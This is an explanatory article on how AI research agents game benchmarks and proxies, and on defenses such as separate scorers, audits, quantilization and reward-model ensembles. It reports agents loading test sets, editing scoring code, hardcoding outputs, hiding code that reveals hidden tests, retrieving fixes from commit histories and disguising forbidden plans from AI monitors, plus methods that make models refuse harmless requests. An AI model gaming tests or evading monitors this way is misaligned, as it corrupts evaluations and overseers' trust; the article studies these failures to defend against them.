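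A benchmark suite is closer to the goal because it tests whether a model can perform tasks such as solving a mathematics problem. PostTrainBench gives an agent one of four small base models, one of seven benchmarks and ten hours on a single data-center GPU. The agent chooses its own data and training methods, but it may not train on the test questions, change the scoring code or submit a different model. An AI judge checks for violations, and any run it flags gets the base model's score.

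The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. The average gives each benchmark a weight proportional to

1 / (official model's score − base model's score),

which favors benchmarks on which official post-training gained little. We can use these weights to calculate where the agent's improvement came from.

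| Benchmark | Base models | After the agent's training | Official models | Points added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 5.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 3.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 1.9 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 1.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 1.3 |
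| AIME (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 0.7 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 0.6 |

About a third of the gain came from function calling, in which a model must write a request to another program in exactly the right format. Another quarter came from GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. The base models scored lower than that because they often failed to answer in the required format. A model could therefore gain the full 17 points by learning to print one of the permitted letters, without learning any science.

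Rank and colleagues also showed the base models a few example questions and answers, with no further training. This raised the average score to 18.1%, an increase two-thirds as large as the best agent's. They expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Reaching 50% would probably require harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or learning from a stronger model.

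Newer agents have moved past the easy range on at least one base model. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 44.8% for the official version. The agent's version beat the official one on function calling (93.5% against 84%) but did much worse on creative writing (13.6% against 49.2%).

In the original study, models trained by agents had already outscored some official models. An agent based on GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent had to raise only that score, while Google needed a model that could also chat, write code and work in several languages. PostTrainBench did not check whether the model's other abilities changed, and Rank and colleagues warn that such a model is more specialized.

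The AI judge flagged 23 runs of newly added agents for contamination, meaning that test material had entered the training data. Some agents loaded the test set directly, while others copied test questions into their scripts and labeled them as synthetic examples, or used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test. Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. This case is harder to judge because studying a model's mistakes is normal engineering, but it becomes a problem when the fix helps with little beyond those questions.

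Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues infer that more capable agents are better at finding ways to break the rules. That may be true, but the evidence comes largely from one model, since the second-place agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no flags.

Developers now target PostTrainBench too. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raise scores on it by giving agents better workflows, and introduces many similar tasks for training the agents themselves. Future scores may therefore be a worse predictor of how well an agent would do on other kinds of research tasks.

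### Two coding benchmarks that stopped working

Training an agent to improve benchmark scores makes sense only if higher scores continue to reflect better models. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that tests designed to challenge models for years now saturate in months. Audits of two popular coding benchmarks show what can happen when scores approach the maximum.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software. A model reads a problem's description and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

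In one example, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. A model that remembers the original fix will pass, but a correct fix that uses another name will fail. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible, and in one case the model's reasoning drew on release notes for the software. All three models that OpenAI probed, each from a different company, could recite details of some problems or their solutions.

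These faults mattered less when models solved 30% of the problems, because most of the unsolved ones were sound. A model that scores 80.9% has only about 95 problems left to solve, and many of those are probably faulty. This is an extremal Goodhart effect. Scores on the test separated weak models from good ones, but further gains increasingly came from models having seen the answers.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to the new test, which its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* described as a clearer signal. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

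We cannot conclude that an honest model should score at most 70%, because while some tests reject correct solutions, others check so little that incomplete ones pass. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. An agent can gain points on these tasks by writing only the parts of a feature that the tests check.

Some models also looked up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) describes a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor closed off the histories and restricted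 internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

That drop is smaller than the 63% might suggest. Successes with a retrieved fix made up about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14 points without retrieved fixes, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks unaided. An agent trained on the benchmark, however, would have earned the same reward for retrieving a fix as for writing one.

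### The length of task a model can complete

METR uses a measure with a more obvious practical meaning, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

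METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's June 2026 estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted such attempts.

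| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Each of these choices has a problem. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Discarding the attempts removed all data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The figure of 270 hours far exceeds the length of the longest task in the set. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

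If developers rewarded an agent for lengthening the horizon and counted every pass as a success, they would give it a strong reason to train models that find exploits. METR's usual rule removes that reward only for cheating that METR detects, so a model could still raise its horizon by cheating less obviously.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI provided. This is a reasonable cross-check on a broken measurement, but it relies on the other scores being sounder.

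### From faster code to faster research

The most direct test of a better model is whether people get more done with it. Even its developer may not be able to tell this from a benchmark. Mynavi News (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat Anthropic's larger Claude Fable 5.1 by 66.4% to 55.8% on a test of command-line work, but Anthropic said the two models differed less in actual use than their benchmark scores suggested.

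Anthropic has also published several measures of how much AI speeds up its own research. For one, it gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

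Anthropic warns against reading 52x as a speed-up in real training, because the figure depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is more informative, since every model began with the same code. An agent could still exploit any property that the correctness checks don't cover.

| What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program after Claude's changes, April 2026 | About 52x the starting speed |
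| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8x the 2024 level |
| Research staff's own estimate of their output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | Median of about 4x their output without AI |
| Pace of AI development, September 2026 | No sustained doubling attributable to AI |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the last finding and also says the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. The results have different baselines, so we cannot divide one by another. But the apparent gain shrinks as the measure gets closer to overall progress, and the larger figures have known weaknesses. Models can write more code than a task needs, and Anthropic says the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also expects the true increase in output to be somewhat below 4x because people tend to overestimate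 how much AI helps them.

A large speed-up in one kind of work can coexist with a modest change overall. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

Under Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cites in its discussion of bottlenecks, the gain from speeding up one part of a project is limited by that part's share of the total time. If optimizing code takes up a fifth of a project's time, a 3x speed-up in that work makes the whole project 1.15 times as fast, and a 52x speed-up makes it 1.24 times as fast. For a 52x speed-up to double the overall pace, optimizing code would have to take up 51% of the time. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

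Choosing among those ideas is harder to score than speeding up code. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models to suggest the next step. An AI judge that knew how each session had ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. How good an agent's judgment appears therefore depends heavily on which decisions the test includes.

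The overall pace of progress is harder to game than any of the other measures, but it is of little use as a training signal because it takes months to observe and also depends on hiring, computing power and the company's choice of projects.

### What a capability score leaves out

Karpathy's agent keeps any change that lowers the loss, so it can deliver 20 useful changes without explaining why any of them works. An explanation could help researchers predict which changes will still work in a much larger model, but the score for a five-minute run does not measure that benefit.

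Capability scores are also weak evidence of safety. METR mainly tested GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities, but it noted that the model tended to cheat and conceal its misbehavior. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded its predecessors on many capability tests. But in tests of agents without Anthropic's extra production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Both models would count as successes under an objective based only on capability.

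Developers could add a safety score to the objective, but the score would be another proxy. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. METR said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehavior, since further training could have taught the model to evade monitoring.

Researchers in other fields can rarely test their work as quickly as AI researchers, who can train a model and test it the same day. Anthropic expects the skills of automated AI researchers to transfer to other sciences, but it points out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. An agent that designs drugs may get quick feedback from a simulation or a laboratory test, but finding out whether its drugs help patients still takes years of trials.

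## Defenses against proxy gaming in research pipelines

Developers who cannot find a safe proxy can still make a flawed one harder to exploit. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues had agents look for ways to train ten known faults out of language models. The study combined several defenses, and the agents' improvements also showed up on tests they had not optimized. Other defenses come from reinforcement learning theory or reforms of human science, and most are untested on research agents.

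### How the August 2026 study scored its agents

For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each training method they tried got about 30 minutes on one GPU. Three to five benchmarks measured the fault in different ways. Chen and colleagues scored each method on each benchmark by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The April weak-to-strong study used a similar measure.

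The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these values. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of their product.

| Gap closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90%, 80%, 10% | 60% | 42% |
| 90%, 90%, 0% | 60% | 0% |

With a geometric mean, a method that neglects one benchmark entirely scores zero overall, however well it does on the others. An agent also gains most by working on its weakest benchmark. In the second row, raising the 10% to 20% increases the geometric mean from 42% to 52%, while raising the 90% to 100% increases it only to 43%.

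The agents submitted trained models to a separate evaluator, which returned only overall scores. The evaluator rejected any model that had become clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. An additional benchmark for each fault stayed hidden under a user account whose files the agents had no permission to read.

Before training a model, an agent also had to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it. The system froze this paper before anyone saw a result, so the agent could not change its explanation to fit the outcome. One AI monitor then checked the code for benchmark data and for training data from stronger models, and another rejected methods whose code did not match the paper.

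### What the agents achieved

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten faults, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Some hidden benchmarks were harder tests than others. For power seeking, the hidden set contained new games from a benchmark the agents had already optimized. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in material it reads, the hidden benchmark tested the model in a new setting where it used tools.

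The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues measured this on the same hidden benchmarks they had used to choose among the leading methods, so luck in that choice may have made the results look slightly better. Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and another rates the responses, is a better check because it played no part in choosing the methods. In the Petri tests, models trained with these methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and length of conversation.

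The team then tested whether agents needed several benchmarks. When agents optimized for only one prompt injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two benchmarks they had not optimized for, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so the model got worse on one of them.

A larger version of this test used jailbreaks. It had three teams of eight agents, and each team optimized a different benchmark. Every team raised its own score, but its winning method barely changed, on average, the scores the team had not optimized. On two of the benchmarks, the methods that closed most of the gap also tended to make the model refuse harmless requests.

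These results are good evidence for using several benchmarks. They do not show that the geometric mean works better than an ordinary average, because no team optimized an average for comparison.

### How far to trust the scores

For each fault, the reported score is the best of roughly 150, so it is biased upward, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmarks had about 200 test examples each. To estimate the bias, suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 75% on four such benchmarks. Sampling error in the combined score is then about 3 percentage points, and the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 8 points too high if their errors were independent. The true bias is probably smaller, since every method was tested on the same questions.

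Luck of this size cannot explain most of the gains, but it matters more for the comparison with people. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which 28 safety researchers submitted ideas. However, the researchers had at most eight hours per idea and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

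The capability check was also weak. It used only 200 questions on following instructions, so a model's score could fall by about 11 points before the evaluator rejected it. Scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop was statistically significant, but drops in all ten are unlikely to be due to chance. The check therefore ruled out a collapse in ability but did not show that the methods were free of side effects.

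In another experiment, a stricter check changed which submission won. Twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of unsafe behavior in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0, but it exceeded the limit on refusals because it made the model less helpful, refusing too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6.

The study covers only faults that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. It also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

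### Which defenses have been tested on agents

The August study tested its defenses mostly in combination, so we cannot tell how much each one contributed. The table adds defenses from other work and lists the main Goodhart effects each defense addresses.

| Defense | Goodhart effects | Evidence from research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Several benchmarks at once | Causal, extremal | Tested on two faults |
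| Fresh data and recomputation | Regressional, extremal | Tested |
| Separate scorer | Adversarial | Tested together with other changes |
| Plans frozen before results | Regressional | Used, but not tested separately |
| Stopping early | Extremal | Suggestive results on two faults |
| Penalties for leaving a base model | Extremal | Tested on chat models instead |
| Quantilization | Extremal, adversarial | Only argued for |
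| Ensembles of reward models | Extremal | Tested on chat models instead |
| Audits | Adversarial | Every run audited; random audits only argued for |
| Lotteries | Causal, adversarial | Only argued for |
| Assessment reform | Causal, adversarial | Designed for human science |

### Fresh data and independent recomputation

Testing on new data removes gains that came from luck on the old questions. Someone has to keep producing new data, though, because a hidden test set stops being independent once developers use it to choose a winner. The reusable holdout and the Ladder let developers use existing data for longer by revealing less with each score.

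An audit tool can lose its independence in the same way. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Petri had served as an outside check in the main experiments, but here it did not, because the agent was optimizing the Petri score.

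Repeating the work can catch problems that rescoring the same model would miss. It did so when Bertran and colleagues had new agents rebuild methods from short descriptions. Without a description, a new agent did only as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the descriptions contained useful information. This check requires at least one more training run per method, which is practical for a few finalists but takes a lot of compute for every candidate.

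Fresh data and recomputation do not help if the new test has the same flaw as the old one, as happened with the mathematics questions in Anthropic's April study.

### Keeping the scorer away from the agent

An agent that calculates its own score can change the calculation. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original code and data from published scientific benchmarks. The agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 pilot tasks, for example by scoring only a favorable part of the test set, editing the scoring program, or hardcoding the final outputs.

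The team then built a stricter environment. The agent improving the model saw only training and validation data, a second agent ran the submitted model on the hidden test set, and a third checked the record of the work for misconduct. Across 25 tasks, the auditing agent flagged no runs. The team repeated the scoring and audits for half of the runs with three other agents and got the same results. The auditors had also caught every known case of cheating in the pilot.

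This is encouraging, but besides separating the roles, the team had also repaired data splits and clarified how to score the tasks, which removed some opportunities and excuses for gaming. That took considerable human work. People had to reproduce each published result, sometimes adding training code that the original authors had not released, and two reviewers checked every task.

A secure score also does not make the research more valuable. Agents beat the best published result on all 20 benchmarks, but mostly by routine engineering such as adjusting learning rates or using larger models. The largest gain, a 64.4% reduction in error on a power-network task, came partly from adding a version of the evaluation measure to the training objective. This is legitimate, but its value depends on how well the measure reflects what engineers need.

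### Fixing the plan before seeing the results

In preregistration, researchers record their hypothesis and analysis before they see the data. This makes it harder to test many hypotheses and then present the luckiest one as the original plan. Preregistration mainly addresses regressional effects. It requires some extra work and gives researchers less freedom to change course without explanation.

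In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and if it approves the plan, it commits to publishing the result whatever it is. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

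Some of this difference may exist because researchers often use registered reports to replicate findings they doubt. But psychologists' hypotheses are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so selective publication or flexible analysis probably accounts for much of the difference.

The frozen papers in the August study resemble preregistration more than registered reports. An agent could not revise its account of a method afterward, but it could submit 150 honest plans and still win with the luckiest. The leaderboard also ranked methods by their results. To copy registered reports fully, developers would have to reward the plan before the experiment. They would then need someone to judge plans, and Si and colleagues found that expert ratings of ideas poorly predicted how the finished projects turned out.

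*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends preregistering studies that use AI agents as experimental subjects. In these studies, researchers can vary the model, prompt and sampling settings until they get the result they want. The paper bases its argument on a comparison with human-subject research, not on a trial of preregistration.

### Stopping early and penalizing departures

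*Embedded Agency* suggests that the four Goodhart effects tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and then adversarial. If so, a pipeline that stops optimizing early may avoid the later ones.

Stopping optimization at the right time requires a measure other than the proxy. Chen and colleagues ran Petri, on which lower scores mean safer behavior, on methods with different ranks on two leaderboards.

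| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A method near the middle was almost as safe as the winner, or slightly safer. This fits the idea that the later gains were mostly specific to the benchmarks. But the team audited only four methods per fault, and it says the results could also reflect real improvement that was too slow to detect. The table gives places as ranks rather than times, so a developer can't use it to decide when to end a run.

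Developers can use a KL penalty instead of stopping, but it prevents some real improvement as well as false improvement and does not reliably protect against rare, enormous errors. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is skeptical of making agents optimize less strongly in general, because it expects the loss of performance to be too large for the approach to be worthwhile.

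The paper is more positive about shortening the period over which an agent optimizes. Training then rewards each step according to an overseer's approval and ignores results beyond a limited horizon. This gives the agent no incentive to take a harmless-looking step that sets up later reward hacking. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method prevented multi-step reward hacking, including on a programming task. In research, though, the overseer would have to recognize a promising step before its results were known.

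### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in 2016 as a more precise way to limit optimization. Instead of taking the highest-scoring option, a quantilizer works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option under some process that developers trust. For research, this might be the methods an agent proposes before it has seen any scores.
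2. Rank the options by their proxy scores.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the base distribution, such as the top 1%.
4. Choose at random from what remains, in proportion to the original probabilities.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula that also handles ties at the cutoff, which would be common with review scores. The formula includes tied options in proportion to their base probabilities until the total reaches q.

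The main appeal of a quantilizer is that it limits expected harm even if nobody knows which options are harmful. It makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If harm is never negative and averages c under the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most c/q.

In the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 had a bug that enormously inflated its score. With 10,000 candidates, about ten have the bug, and a pipeline that keeps the top scorer always picks one of them.

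| How the pipeline chooses among 10,000 | Chance of picking a bug | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | About 100% | 0.00 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 10% | 1.72 |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 1% | 1.23 |

Choosing from the top 1% recovers much of the 2.72 that the pipeline would achieve without bugs. A smaller fraction would not be better, because the top 0.1% contains only ten candidates, most of them with bugs. A developer who did not know how common the bugs were could easily choose the wrong q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how an agent could adjust the cutoff from experience.

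*Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The method's main weakness is that someone has to supply a mostly good heap. If the agent that proposes the methods has already learned to exploit the proxy, its proposals are not a safe base distribution. The guarantee also covers only a single choice, so the risks can add up if a pipeline builds each choice on the last.

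### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models. A developer can average the scores, use the lowest, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. Suppose three reward models give one paper 9, 9 and 3, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first paper wins if the scores are averaged (7 to 6) but loses if the lowest score is used (3 to 6). Using the lowest score makes it harder to win by exploiting an error in only one model.

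*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles on chat models, again with a larger reward model standing in for human judgment. In best-of-n sampling, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement among its members prevented the usual fall in real performance. Simple averaging did not always prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

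Running several reward models takes more computing resources than running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the resources needed by giving one reward model three separate output layers. This performed about as well as three full models.

Ensembles work best when their members make different mistakes. Three judges trained on the same citation data would probably all favor fashionable topics, and taking the lowest score would not correct that. The geometric mean in the August study is a similar defense, since a method cannot win with high scores on only some of the benchmarks. It may be more robust because the benchmarks came mostly from different sources, though the benchmarks could also share a flaw, such as rewarding refusals.

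### Audits and lotteries

Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read the full record of every run, including the agents' reasoning. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In ten cases, an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

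Auditing a random sample would take less work. With cheating this rare, 80 random audits would find about two cases, enough to estimate the rate roughly but not to protect the final choice from cheating. Auditing the top three methods for each of the ten faults makes more sense for that purpose, and it requires only 30 audits.

Random audits can also deter cheating if their results affect what the agent learns. Suppose an honest run earns a reward of 1 and a successful cheat earns 2. If an audit always detects cheating and cancels the reward, developers must audit more than half of all runs to make the expected reward for cheating lower than the reward for honesty. If the audit instead replaces the reward with a penalty of 9, they need to audit only slightly more than one run in eleven.

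Real audits miss things, and training against a monitor could teach an agent to hide its reasoning. The study's agents were reportedly not trying hard to evade detection. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* also argues for using AI to check papers' claims, but supports this with a model rather than a trial.

A pipeline could use a lottery to select among manuscripts that meet a minimum standard. An agent would then gain nothing by raising a passing paper's score from 7 to 8, although it would still benefit from pushing a weak paper just over the threshold. The lottery would also sometimes reject better manuscripts in favor of worse ones. Some research funders use lotteries, including New Zealand's Health Research Council for grants to unusual projects and the Swiss National Science Foundation for proposals of similar quality near the funding cutoff. A quantilizer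 is also a kind of lottery, in which the proxy score determines which options are eligible.

### Changing what institutions reward

Reformers have also tried to make human scientists' careers depend less on proxies. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, asks institutions not to use journal impact factors to judge individual papers or researchers. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), formed in 2022, commit to basing assessment mainly on qualitative judgment, supported by metrics.

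These reforms address causal and adversarial effects by reducing what people can gain from a higher number, which may make the number more informative again. But careful reading takes time that committees often lack. Qualitative judgment can also favor well-known names or personal connections, which is partly why Italy introduced citation thresholds. Signing a declaration does not guarantee that a committee will stop looking at impact factors.

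Developers could follow the same principle by using citations or benchmark scores as background information for a person choosing among an agent's projects. This is harder during training, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt. If people replace the citation count with written assessments, they still have to convert these into a reward, and the agent will then optimize for the assessors' judgment.
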